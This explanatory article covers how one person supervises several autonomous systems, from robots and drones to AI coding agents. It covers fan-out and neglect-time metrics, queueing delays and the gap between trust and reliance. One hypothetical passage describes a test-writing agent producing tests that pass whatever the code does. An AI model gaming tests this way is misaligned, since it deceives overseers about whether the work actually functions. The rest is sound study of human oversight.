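# One person supervising several autonomous systems: stepping in when needed, reviewing everything, and calibrated trust

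## What it means to supervise several autonomous systems

In supervisory control, a person directs one or more machines that work unaided for a time, and steps in when something needs a human decision. Engineers first developed it for undersea vehicles and space robots. It now also describes a growing part of what software developers do with AI coding agents, which are programs that carry out instructions in ordinary language by reading files, running commands and changing code over many steps.

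*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer with three sessions of the agent Claude Code open at once. One builds a user interface feature, one fixes a server bug, and one writes tests. The server session stops to ask for clarification, and the developer answers while the other two continue. When the interface session finishes, the developer looks over the result and asks for a dark colour theme. Three sessions was also the usual number for eight of the 14 developers interviewed for the paper, and one had handed small, separate issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. All 14 came from a single research organisation, and the invitation asked for people with long practice in parallel sessions, so these numbers describe experienced users.

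Each session in this scene is a *system*, meaning a robot, vehicle or software agent that works for a time without human input. The developer is the *supervisor*, the person responsible for one or more systems who can inspect, redirect or stop them. Someone who can watch a screen but cannot change what happens is not a supervisor.

### Who closes the control loop

Later work on supervisory control builds on a description by Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His description is based on the control loop, in which sensors measure the state of something, a controller compares the measurement with a goal, actuators act on the difference, and the sensors measure again. A driver closes this loop with eyes, hands and feet, while under supervisory control a computer closes it. The person specifies goals and constraints, typically as rules of the form "if the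 sensors show this pattern, take that action", and the machine carries out the task with its own sensors, memory and actuators. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, Sheridan (2020) compares the person's role to a boss's role with a human subordinate.

Distance gave engineers an early reason to let machines control their own movements. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* reports that, by 1965, laboratory experiments had shown that a person steering a remote arm or vehicle over a delayed signal has to make a small move, wait to see its effect, and move again. A machine that senses and corrects its own movements avoids this wait. It can also react sooner than a distant person when it is about to hit an obstacle or drop what it holds, so local control is useful even without a delay. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*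 (1978) reviews the same division of labour between person and machine for underwater search, recovery and manipulation.

One person supervising several machines is the last stage in Sheridan's account of how the technology develops. At first the operator works on the task by hand, then through displays and controls, then through a computer that arranges the information and runs fixed sequences. Later the computer responds to feedback without the operator for short periods. Designers then split its work between a computer beside the person, which helps with planning and diagnosis, and one at the remote site, which acts fast. With this split, one person can in principle supervise several remote sites.

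The supervisor's remaining work is a cycle of planning the task, teaching the plan to the machine, monitoring progress, intervening when necessary and learning from the outcome. (Sheridan, in *Automation*, counts six functions because he lists diagnosing a problem separately from intervening.) The developer with three sessions goes through the whole cycle. She plans when she decides that the three tasks can proceed side by side, and teaches when she writes the instructions. She monitors by glancing at the logs and intervenes by answering the question about the bug. She learns if she then writes down what the agent should have been told from the start, which will spare her the same question next week.

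Coding agents have changed some of these activities. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects and asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervised. Planning and teaching had largely merged, since an agent can act directly on a plan written in plain language. Learning had partly moved from the developer's memory to files that the agent reads before the next task. Monitoring had split into three activities. Developers *monitored* when they read the agent's reasoning and file changes as these appeared, and *reviewed* when they examined the finished work. In between, many *waited*. One participant used this time to plan and launch the next task, while another did other work or watched YouTube.

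That waiting does not fit well with an older definition of the supervisor. *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019) quotes Sheridan's 1992 description of someone "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer". A developer who watches YouTube while the agent works receives no information from it. Yet these stretches are when a supervisor has attention to spare for another system.

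Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, describe supervision as two loops, an inner one between the robot and the world and an outer one between the robot and the person. With one robot, both loops can stay closed. With several, each robot keeps its inner loop, but the person can close the outer loop for only one robot at a time, neglecting the rest. The supervisor therefore has to decide which robot to attend to next, which is unnecessary with only one.

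Crandall and Cummings assume that the robots' tasks are independent. That assumption often fails for coding agents, because two of them may need to edit the same file. The supervisor then has to divide and sequence the work so that the agents do not interfere with each other. Long and colleagues call this *coordination* and distinguish it from *monitoring*, by which they mean following live activity and working out which session needs a person.

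### From approving each step to answering alarms

Supervisors differ most in how much of the work they review. Under *continuous review*, the supervisor inspects every action or output before or as it takes effect. Under *intermittent intervention*, the systems run unattended, and the supervisor steps in only when called or when a check shows a need. Most real arrangements fall between these two.

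Approving each step is the simplest form of continuous review. The agent proposes a command, then waits for the supervisor to read it and approve or refuse it. If the supervisor reads every proposal, no command runs unseen. But an agent can't proceed while the supervisor is busy, and with three agents, at least two requests can be waiting at once.

Watching a live feed is similar, but the system does not stop, so an error takes effect unless the supervisor notices it and acts in time. How close this comes to continuous review depends on how much the feed shows and how many systems share it. A person who watches a single agent's every command is reviewing continuously. *Attention and Communication* (Nickerson and Skiena, 2005) describes a supervisor who gives slight but constant attention to an overview map on which many robots move toward a destination. The map shows only the robots' positions,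 not whether a particular robot is handling its surroundings well.

Inspection can also come at the end. A developer may leave an agent alone for an hour and then read every changed line before the change enters the product. This is intermittent intervention during the run, because the agent works unattended, and continuous review at the end, because no output takes effect without inspection. Many developers in Park and colleagues' study worked roughly this way. If the developer reads only one change in five and lets the others through, the arrangement is close to intermittent intervention. Nickerson and Skiena's periodic polling, in which the operator occasionally checks that a vehicle is all right, is also close to it.

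At one extreme, a supervisor steps in only when an alarm signals a need. In Crandall and Cummings's experiment, each participant sent simulated robots through a maze to collect objects, controlling one robot at a time. An indicator lit up beside a robot's button when the robot had reached its goal or an object, when it was carrying an object and had no order to leave, or when it was still inside the maze in the last minute without such an order. An unlit indicator meant satisfactory progress. A supervisor who works this way depends on the alarm as well as the robot, because a fault that triggers no alarm looks like satisfactory progress.

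Long and colleagues found that developers most often returned to a session because it had finished, had asked a question, had hit an error, or was taking too long. The last signal comes with no message. In one example, a deployment that should have taken two or three minutes was still running after ten. To notice that, the supervisor has to know how long the job should take and check the time.

A single system can move along this range within minutes. Nickerson and Skiena imagine three self-driving cars that cope well with ordinary streets but not with roundabouts. The operator starts paying attention to a car shortly before it enters a roundabout, takes full control while it is inside, and otherwise leaves it alone. The scheme fails if two cars reach roundabouts at the same time, so the operator has to space them out in advance. Nickerson and Skiena also distinguish how long a robot can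 act alone from how long people are willing to leave it alone, which may be shorter because the robot could hurt someone if it failed.

These arrangements are often classified by whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) defines a human in the loop as one who influences most or all of a system's decisions, a human on the loop as one who supervises but usually need not intervene, and a human out of the loop as one who rarely does either. "On the loop" covers both a person who watches a live feed constantly and a person who does something else until an alarm sounds, although the two jobs make very different demands.

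Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people without specifying what the human does. They want designers to state, among other things, whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or waits to be told to act. They also distinguish a loop of information, in which a person only learns what is happening, from a loop of control, in which the person's decision changes what happens next. Their criticism is aimed at software that makes decisions, for instance in medical triage, and they accept that robot control contains a genuine loop. Their questions are just as useful for a fleet of robots or a set of coding agents, because "a human oversees every system" is true of almost every arrangement described here and so doesn't distinguish between them.

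### Trust and reliance

A supervisor who does not inspect everything leaves something to the system. The word "trust" can blur this act with the expectation that the system will do its task. Here, *trust* means only the expectation, and *reliance* means the observable act of leaving a task or decision to the system. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) take this distinction from John Lee and Katrina See, who in 2004 defined trust in automation as an "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

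Suppose the developer has caught the test-writing agent producing tests that pass no matter what the code does, and she expects more of the same. But the release goes out in an hour and the other two agents have questions waiting, so she accepts the new tests without reading them. She relies on the agent completely despite having little trust in it. A colleague may expect flawless work from the same agent and still read every line because company rules require it.

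Lack of time is one of several reasons why people's reliance on a system may not match their trust in it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) mentions the wish to save time, reduce workload, avoid risks or explore what a system can do. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) adds the difficulty of the task and the person's confidence. Scharowski and colleagues conclude that trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it.

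Inferring the developer's expectations from her behaviour is no safer. A record of which changes she accepted unread shows that she relied on the systems, but not what she expected of them. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) cites Lee and See for the same point, that trusting behaviour does not necessarily indicate a trusting attitude. It also cites later researchers who added that an observer can attribute a trusting act to a trusting attitude only after looking at the whole situation.

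Some researchers have used "trust" to mean an act, and others an attitude. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments that differ in this way. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and defined trust as the share of cases in which people followed the machine's prediction. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues showed people an algorithm for university admissions and used a questionnaire to measure trust as an attitude.

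The distinction matters more as the number of systems grows. While the developer answers the agent with the server bug, she is relying on the other two, whether or not she trusts them. She could stop them, but then she would lose the work they might have done meanwhile. So a supervisor of several systems relies on most of them most of the time, but she can still use her trust in each one to decide how soon and how closely to check it.

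### Three questions about the arrangement

A person supervising several systems can get more done because the systems keep working while the person is busy elsewhere. The person can also gain time by reading faster or checking less. It matters which of these produces the gain, because each has a different limit. The usual measure is *fan-out*, the number of systems one person can keep working at once.

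Many laboratory studies of trust examine *trust calibration*, the match between a person's trust or reliance and how reliable the system is. In a common design, used in the hotel-review experiment, participants decide on each item in a series with the machine's prediction at hand. This is a form of continuous review because a person judges every item.

In deployment, a remote assistant for a fleet of driverless taxis, or a developer running three agents, has to decide where to look before there is anything to judge. That person never sees much of what the systems do. Someone who is well calibrated when judging single outputs may or may not be good at choosing which system to look at, and when.

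## Why the gain grows with the number of systems

In most supervisory work, the supervisor runs out of time before running out of machines. A company can buy another robot, and a developer can open another agent session in seconds, but neither can add hours to the supervisor's day. How much one person gets done with machines therefore depends mainly on how much of their time each task takes.

Under continuous review, each hour of machine work takes an hour of the supervisor's attention. A faster machine shortens the task, which leaves less to watch, but doesn't change that ratio. Intermittent intervention frees much of the hour, but output rises only if the supervisor uses the freed time for another task. The best use is usually supervising a second system, which also needs only a little attention. So output should rise most when one person covers several systems and steps in only when needed.

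Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand. A machine takes 20 minutes and needs a person for only 2 of them, for instance to give instructions. Someone working by hand finishes two tasks an hour, and someone who watches one machine from start to finish completes three. Someone who leaves the machine alone for the other 18 minutes of each task also completes three, but is needed for only 6 minutes of the hour and has 54 free.

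If the person spends the 54 minutes doing the same kind of task by hand, the total rises to 4.8 tasks. A second machine would add three tasks and take only 6 more minutes of the person's time. Each further machine would do the same, until ten machines fill the hour.

| Arrangement | Tasks per hour | Person's minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 2 | 30 |
| One machine, watched throughout | 3 | 20 |
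| One machine, left alone | 3 | 2 |
| One machine, left alone, while the person works by hand | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Ten machines, left alone | 30 | 2 |

Ten machines can produce at most thirty, and only if every task succeeds, no two machines need the person at once, and the person takes no extra time to move from one machine to the next.

Improving the machines also has different effects in the two arrangements. If engineers cut the 18 unattended minutes to 9, someone who watches one machine finishes about 5.5 tasks an hour instead of 3. Someone who leaves the machines alone still can't exceed 30 tasks an hour, because each task still takes two minutes of human time, though six machines are now enough to reach that limit. If engineers instead cut the two minutes to one, the watcher's output rises only from 3 to about 3.2 tasks an hour, while the limit for the person who leaves the machines alone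 doubles to 60.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, turned this reasoning into a set of measures in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). They wanted robots that let one person do more with the same amount of attention, and considered robots that need no human an interesting but marginal goal. They needed the measures to tell whether a new design made better use of a person's attention.

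Their measures rest on two durations. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long a supervisor can leave a system alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the supervisor needs to bring the system back to acceptable performance, including the time to understand its situation. Together they give the fan-out:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

For the machine in the example, this is (18 + 2) / 2, or 10. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) explains the formula by counting how many interactions fit into one neglect time. While one machine runs alone for 18 minutes, the person can deal with nine others for 2 minutes each, which makes ten machines in total.

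Fan-out is also the most that output can multiply when a supervisor steps in only when needed instead of watching continuously. Continuous review takes NT + IT of the person's time per task, while intermittent intervention takes only IT. The ratio of the first to the second is the fan-out, which is 10 in the example, so output rises from 3 tasks an hour to 30.

The reciprocal of the formula is what Olsen and Goodrich call *robot attention demand*, the share of the supervisor's time that one robot takes up. In the example it is a tenth, which leaves 54 minutes of the hour as free time. For a car with a human driver it is close to 1, because the driver can hardly look away, so even a very good driver could not handle a second car at the same time.

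Neglect time depends on the robot, the standard of performance the supervisor accepts, and the difficulty of the task. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes and forced them to leave each robot for a set period, during which they did arithmetic or guided a second robot. A robot that had received a series of points to visit was still working at about 40% of its capacity after 30 seconds alone. Robots steered by joystick, or told only what to do at the next junction, had dropped to zero or close to it. A supervisor who accepts 30% of capacity can therefore leave the first kind of robot for more than half a minute, but one who insists on 50% has to return sooner. Clutter and extra junctions shorten the time further. A fan-out figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the standard of performance and the difficulty of the task.

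Lengthening neglect time does not always help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its operator can ignore it for longer. If the machine in the example ran at half speed, its neglect time would be 36 minutes and its fan-out 19, but the operator would need almost twice as many machines to reach the same limit of 30 tasks an hour. Making a robot more independent also doesn't help if it then needs much longer instructions. Olsen and Goodrich imagine one that accepts orders only as statements in formal logic. It might run unaided for a long time, but writing the orders could take more time than its independence saves.

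The formula applies to identical robots with independent tasks. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the supervisor to deal with all the others. One robot with a short neglect time can therefore limit the size of the team. If it can run alone for only 6 minutes, and each of the others needs 2 minutes of attention, the supervisor has time for only three others before returning, even if those three could have waited 18 minutes. This check is somewhat strict, since a supervisor could visit that robot more often than the rest.

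### Testing the formula on simulated robots

Testing whether the formula describes what people do requires measuring its terms, and neglect time turned out to be the hardest to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), first tried to measure it without a user. They put a simulated robot at a random place, gave it a random goal, and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than the times people actually left the robots alone.

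Videotapes of the sessions showed why. When people saw a robot heading for a dead end, they redirected it before it got there. They often did not trust a robot to get around small obstacles, so they gave it short, safe goals instead of distant ones. Users could also be watching a robot while it moved, so they were not free for all of its running time.

Olsen and Wood therefore replaced neglect time with *activity time* (AT), the time from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. A computer can log this without knowing what the user is paying attention to. Their formula is

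fan-out = AT / IT

and activity time relates to neglect time by AT = O × IT + NT, where O is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is also active. A car moves nearly all the time that its driver is steering, so O is about 1. With almost no neglect time, AT is about equal to IT, and the fan-out is 1. A factory robot stands still during a day of setup, so O is 0, but it may then run for months.

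The two formulas agree when O is 1. When O is 0, the newer one gives a slightly lower figure because it includes only the systems that are active at a given moment. If each machine in the example stands still during its two minutes of instruction, the person can look after ten machines, but only nine are running at any time.

Interaction time was harder to observe than activity time because people spend most of it thinking. Olsen and Wood list four parts: checking on all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing and what its problem is, working out what it should do, and giving the command. Only the last is easy to observe, so they measured fan-out directly by giving people far more robots than they could use and counting how many were active on average. They divided activity time by this count and called the result interaction effort. If the formula is right, interaction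 effort should depend on the controls and not on how clever the robot is.

Three types of simulated robot shared one set of controls. The simple type drove straight at its goal until it hit something. The bouncing type could get round small obstacles but got trapped in dead ends. The planning type sensed nearby obstacles and computed a short path round them. Students who worked alone for a fixed payment often did not try hard, so Olsen and Wood organised races with cash prizes. Eight people each ran eight races in mazes with 18 robots and 10 targets. A second competition used mazes with fewer obstacles.

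| Robot type | Obstacle density | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bouncing | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Planning | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

Fan-out was more than three times as high with the planning robots as with the simple robots in the denser mazes, and almost five times as high in the sparser mazes. Interaction effort barely changed, and the differences were not statistically significant in either competition.

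The average number of active robots equals the rate at which a person issues commands multiplied by how long each command keeps a robot active. Activity time divided by fan-out is therefore the average time between commands. These figures suggest that people issued commands at about the same pace whichever robots they had, and that the better robots did more with each command. This fits the premise that the person's time limits output. The figures don't show how long an interaction lasts, because Olsen and Wood calculated interaction effort from activity time and fan-out instead of timing it.

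The formula worked less well in some conditions. When a smaller display forced people to scroll around the maze, interaction effort rose by 25% for the bouncing robots, 26% for the planning ones and 46% for the simple ones, although the controls were still identical for all three. People using the simple robots now handled barely more than one at a time and spent most of their effort entering commands. In another competition, Olsen and Wood varied the speed of the bouncing robots. People kept 4.44 robots active at the slowest speed, with an interaction effort of 3.51, and 1.62 at the fastest, with an effort of 2.53. Olsen and Wood suggest that more active robots require more checking and switching. If so, interaction time grows as the supervisor takes on more systems, and a formula that treats it as fixed will give too high a number for large teams.

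Crandall and colleagues asked whether measurements from one robot at a time could predict how a team of robots would perform. They measured neglect and interaction times with 13 people and two ways of controlling a robot. The person either told the robot what to do at the next junction or pointed to a region and let the robot plan its own route. From these times, they predicted how long a person with three robots would need to collect nine goals. They made a prediction for each of the four possible mixes of the two methods at each of three levels of maze difficulty. Then 24 other people did the task.

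The predictions were close to the results in the easier mazes, and the predicted ranking of the four mixes was almost exactly right throughout. In harder mazes, people whose robots mostly needed instructions at each junction finished much sooner than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so these overloaded participants spread their robots over the maze, waited for a goal to appear near one, and ignored the rest. The experiment is good evidence that the two times can be used to compare designs. It is weaker evidence about large fan-outs, since nobody had more than three robots.

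Figures from other tasks can be far below ten. In *Plan or not* (2014), participants directed a remote robot in a search-and-rescue task and solved puzzles in the time left over. The fan-out calculated from their attention was 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. By this calculation, the robot took up about 43% of the person's time with planning and 60% without it. Planning freed a useful amount of attention, but not enough for the person to supervise three robots.

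### How long the supervisor expects a system to cope

Olsen and Wood found that people cut a robot's unattended time short when they did not trust it. Their activity time combines this effect with the robot's own limits, so a low figure could mean a poor robot or a cautious user. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can operate without help from how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on how many robots one person can manage, the *potential* fan-out. The number a person manages in practice, the *actual* fan-out, depends on both the robot's ability and the person's estimate of it.

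The machine in the example can run alone for 18 minutes, but suppose its supervisor expects only 8 and comes back then, spending 2 minutes on each visit. Using 8 instead of 18 in the original formula lowers the fan-out from 10 to 5. Each task now takes 4 minutes of human time, because one of the two visits is unnecessary. The limit therefore falls from 30 tasks an hour to 15, even though the machine is as good as before.

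If the estimate is too long, machines stand idle instead. A supervisor of ten machines who expects each to run for 30 minutes leaves each one idle for 12 minutes. The ten then produce about 19 tasks an hour, even though the supervisor has time to spare. This assumes that a machine stops when it needs help; one that carried on and did damage would be worse than an idle one.

In one study, Perkins and colleagues compared their model's predictions with those of the two most widely used fan-out models. Both older models predicted higher fan-outs than people achieved, and the new model was more accurate. The further a person's estimate of the robot's ability was from its real ability, the further actual fan-out fell below potential fan-out. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports a second study, in a new test environment with several sources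 of uncertainty, where the new model was again more accurate. The new model also stays within a fixed limit after correction for measurement error, which the older models do not. The older models are sensitive to measurement error because they divide by interaction time. If someone records an interaction time of one minute in the example instead of two, the calculated fan-out rises from 10 to 19.

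Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, brings together three successive experiments and concludes that better autonomy alone does not let a person manage more robots. The number a person can manage depends on whether their pattern of attention matches what the robots can do. All these results come from one research group, but they agree with an older finding that Olsen and Wood reached in a different way and without looking for it.

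Returning to a robot early can be the right choice, though. Olsen and Wood's participants saved a robot a detour by turning it away from a dead end before it stopped. A robot that is still moving may already be wasting time. If researchers measure its ability only by how long it keeps moving, some of the gap between ability and estimate will reflect the supervisor's good judgement.

*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* appears to support the opposite conclusion. Using mathematical analysis and simulation, it finds that the largest team a person can handle is always at least as large as the fan-out. This may be because running times vary from task to task, so there are moments when none of ten machines needs the supervisor, who can then attend to an eleventh. This result and that of Perkins and colleagues can both be right, because the first concerns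 what a good schedule allows and the second concerns what people do. Neither changes the limit in the example, where 60 minutes of attention at 2 minutes per task allow 30 tasks, however many machines there are.

A supervisor can raise that limit by instructing several systems at once. If one two-minute instruction starts three machines, each task takes 40 seconds of human time and the limit becomes 90 tasks an hour. Perkins finds that large teams need such group commands, but that the operator then sees less of each robot and has less control over it.

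### Linked tasks, urgent tasks and slow checks

So far, we have assumed that each system has its own task, can wait for the supervisor, and produces work that needs no checking. Real work often differs on all three points.

Links between tasks can help, as in Crandall and colleagues' mazes, where a robot that was already close could do another's job. They hurt when the supervisor has to keep the systems from getting in each other's way, as with the developer whose agents need to edit the same file. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* distinguishes these situations by how quickly management gets harder as robots are added. With independent robots, the difficulty grows in proportion to their number, and fan-out is a suitable measure. When the robots have to coordinate closely and the human is responsible for the coordination, it grows faster. If any two systems might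 conflict, the supervisor has 3 pairs to think about with three systems and 45 with ten. Each new system then takes more of the supervisor's time than the one before, and at some point adding another reduces the total work done.

If one task needs the result of another, a second machine can only wait. Olsen and Wood ran into a similar problem when they started all their robots in one corner of the maze. The robots at the front blocked the way to the unexplored area, and people concentrated on those few instead of bringing up the rest. Olsen and Wood call this *task saturation*, meaning that the task cannot use as many robots as the person could control. The gain then stops growing even though the supervisor has time for more systems.

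Tasks that can't be left half done cause another problem, because neglect time is an average and doesn't show when a system will need help. A coding agent with a question can usually wait for the answer. The time a system spends needing attention before it gets any is called *wait time*. A car that needs a remote driver in the middle of a roundabout can't wait, and the driver can't leave it there to help another. Suppose each of ten systems needs its supervisor a tenth of the time, at unpredictable moments. According to the formula, one person can supervise all ten. But whenever one of them needs help, there is a 61% chance that at least one of the others does too. With only two systems, the chance is 10%. One person can therefore cover several such systems, but far fewer than the formula suggests, unless the moments of need can be spread out in advance or the systems can stop safely.

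False alarms also reduce the number of systems one person can supervise, because they take up the supervisor's time without moving any task forward. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, object that fan-out assumes the operator switches from robot to robot in an orderly sequence and is never called without cause.

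The argument is weakest for work that takes as long to check as to produce, because checking is part of the human time per task. Suppose someone must spend 18 minutes reading the result of each 18-minute run. Including the instructions, each task then takes 20 minutes of human time. The fan-out drops to 1.9, and the limit is 3 tasks an hour, the same as when the person watched one machine from start to finish. If reading takes 28 minutes, the limit is 2 an hour, the same as working by hand. More machines would only add to the unread work, which is now a familiar complaint among software teams that use coding agents.

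Much therefore depends on whether a finished result is quicker to judge than to produce. If reading takes 4 minutes instead of 18, the limit is 10 tasks an hour. A supervisor can also read only some of the results. Reading one in five, at 18 minutes each, cuts the average human time per task to 5.6 minutes and raises the limit to almost 11 tasks an hour. However, any mistakes in the other four reach the user unless something else catches them.

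## What limits how many systems one person can supervise

Ten machines can finish 30 tasks an hour only if the supervisor responds to each one as soon as it needs attention. In practice, machines wait, and they wait longer as one person supervises more of them. These waits largely determine how far a real team falls short of the fan-out formula.

### Why a machine waits

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, trace the lost time to three causes. A machine waits during an interaction, while the supervisor works out what is wrong and what to do. It waits in a queue while the supervisor is busy with another machine. And it waits unnoticed if the supervisor hasn't realised that it needs anything. Interaction time already includes the first of these, so Cummings and Mitchell add only queueing and unnoticed waits to the formula,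 as wait time (WT):

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With no waits, this is the original formula. An experiment measured the waits by having 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences. The aircraft followed planned routes by themselves. The supervisor changed the plans when something unexpected happened and, with most versions of the software, gave the commands to arm and fire. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

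Waits during interactions averaged 81.5 seconds, waits in the queue 35 seconds and unnoticed waits 263.7 seconds, so most of the lost time came from needs that people missed. Cummings and Mitchell counted a wait as unnoticed only if an aircraft needed something while the person was doing no other task. Typically, the person had forgotten to fire and left an aircraft circling, or had let one fly into a danger area.

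More help from the software did not solve this. One version predicted busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. In the harder session, people using this version became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Another version armed and fired by itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds. Even with that version, including the waits lowered the calculated fan-out by 36%, and with the worst version by 67%. Only three people used each version, and everyone had four aircraft, so these percentages are calculations from a small sample, not observed limits.

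### A queue with one supervisor

Even a supervisor who notices every need at once will keep some machines waiting. Take the machines from the earlier example, but let their times vary. Each runs alone for 18 minutes on average, then stops until the supervisor has given it an average of 2 minutes of attention. Both times are random and follow an exponential distribution, which means that short times are common, long ones are rare, and the time already elapsed doesn't help to predict the time remaining. Queueing theory gives these results:

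| Machines | Tasks per hour, no waiting | Tasks per hour, random times | Average wait in minutes | Share of time supervisor is busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 14.3 | 1.0 | 48% |
| 10 | 30 | 25.0 | 4.0 | 83% |
| 15 | 30 | 29.4 | 10.6 | 98% |

Going from five machines to ten adds almost 11 tasks an hour. Going from ten to fifteen adds only about four tasks an hour and more than doubles the average wait. With ten machines, the supervisor is idle 17% of the time, but at other times several machines are waiting, and the supervisor can't use the idle time to handle them.

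This table shows no sharp limit. Each extra machine adds less output and more waiting, so the best number depends on how much harm a minute of waiting does. Fifteen machines may be worthwhile if a stopped one only loses time, but five may be too many if a stopped one blocks a road.

The extended formula doesn't capture this trade-off well because it adds the machine's waiting time to the supervisor's interaction time, although a waiting machine takes up none of the supervisor's time. With ten machines and a 4-minute wait, it gives a fan-out of 18 / (2 + 4) + 1 = 4. But four machines would finish fewer than 12 tasks an hour, while ten finish 25. Stopping at four makes sense only if cutting the average wait to about 40 seconds matters more than finishing the extra tasks.

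Supervisors can shorten the queue by sharing machines. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, a NASA study, applies queueing theory to teams of remote pilots who jointly manage a larger number of aircraft. In the example, two supervisors who each have ten machines finish a combined 50 tasks an hour. If they share all twenty, they finish almost 53, and the average wait drops from 4 minutes to under 3, because a machine no longer waits for one supervisor while the other is free. But each supervisor then has to be ready to handle any of the twenty machines.

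These figures apply only if the machines need help independently. With ten independent machines, all ten are stopped at the same time for less than a second per hour on average. A shared cause can stop them all together, as a power cut might do to a fleet of driverless taxis. The first machine then gets help immediately, the last waits 18 minutes, and the average wait is 9 minutes instead of 4. For five machines, the average rises from 1 minute to 4. A supervisor who has coped easily for months may therefore be overwhelmed by a shared fault, unless a single remedy fixes every machine.

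### What happened when people got more robots

Cummings and Mitchell always gave people four aircraft, but the number of robots varied in the maze experiment described earlier. *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) reports how 12 people divided their time when they had two, four, six or eight robots. Each person did six eight-minute sessions. They scored a point for every object brought out of the maze and lost a point for every robot still inside at the end. To pick up an object, they had to find a named city on a map of the United States, which stood in for tasks such as identifying something in a video.

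The times below are averages for one cycle, in which a robot receives attention, works alone and then waits.

| Robots | Attention (seconds) | Working alone (seconds) | Waiting (seconds) | Share of cycle spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 18% |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 33% |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 43% |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 50% |

With eight robots, each spent half its time waiting, so on average only four were working or receiving attention. With six robots the average was 3.4, so the two extra robots added little work.

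The scores fit this. People with two robots collected just under eight objects, and people with six or eight collected about three more. The bigger teams also fetched objects from deeper in the maze, so the gain in work was somewhat larger than the gain in objects. But people with six or eight robots also left more robots behind. Some misjudged how fast the robots moved or how long it would take to find a city, and some had too many robots in the maze near the end. Scores were highest with between four and six robots, though a different penalty for losing a robot would move that range.

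Both versions of the fan-out formula predicted this range badly. With the times in the table, the original formula gives a fan-out of about 2 from the two-robot sessions and 4.3 from the eight-robot sessions. The extended formula's results vary less, but all are below 2.

The original formula's prediction rises because neglect time depended partly on how many robots each person supervised. Crandall and Cummings observed that people with few robots micromanaged them, changing a robot's goal or route whenever it seemed to behave oddly. People with more robots left each one alone until it reached its destination, and they sent robots on longer trips. A trial with only two systems per supervisor may therefore make the systems look less independent than they are.

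People also got worse at deciding which robot to help next. Crandall and Cummings used a simulation to estimate the best choice at each moment, and the share of people's choices that matched it fell as the team grew. With a larger team, then, more robots are waiting for help and the supervisor is less likely to pick the right one.

### Switching between systems and choosing the next

Moving to another system takes time even when the choice is obvious, because the supervisor has to understand that system's situation again. Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation. They could not measure it, because their software recorded when a person selected an aircraft but not when the person understood its problem. Crandall and Cummings estimated that their participants took about 1.7 seconds to switch to another robot, whatever the size of the team. That figure covers deciding which robot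 to help, but the time to understand the robot's situation is not separated from the rest of the interaction.

Interaction time should include the time a supervisor needs to reorient after switching machines. Measurements taken with a single machine include almost none of this time, because the supervisor never switches. If reorientation adds one minute to the two minutes in the example, the limit falls from 30 tasks an hour to 20.

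The order in which the supervisor attends to machines also affects how long they wait. Suppose three machines stop at almost the same moment and need 6, 2 and 1 minutes of attention. If the supervisor takes them in that order, the machines wait 0, 6 and 8 minutes, an average of 4.7. If the supervisor starts with the shortest, the waits are 0, 1 and 3 minutes, an average of 1.3. The supervisor works for nine minutes either way, but the machines return to work sooner on average. However, a machine with a long problem may wait a very long time if short requests keep arriving.

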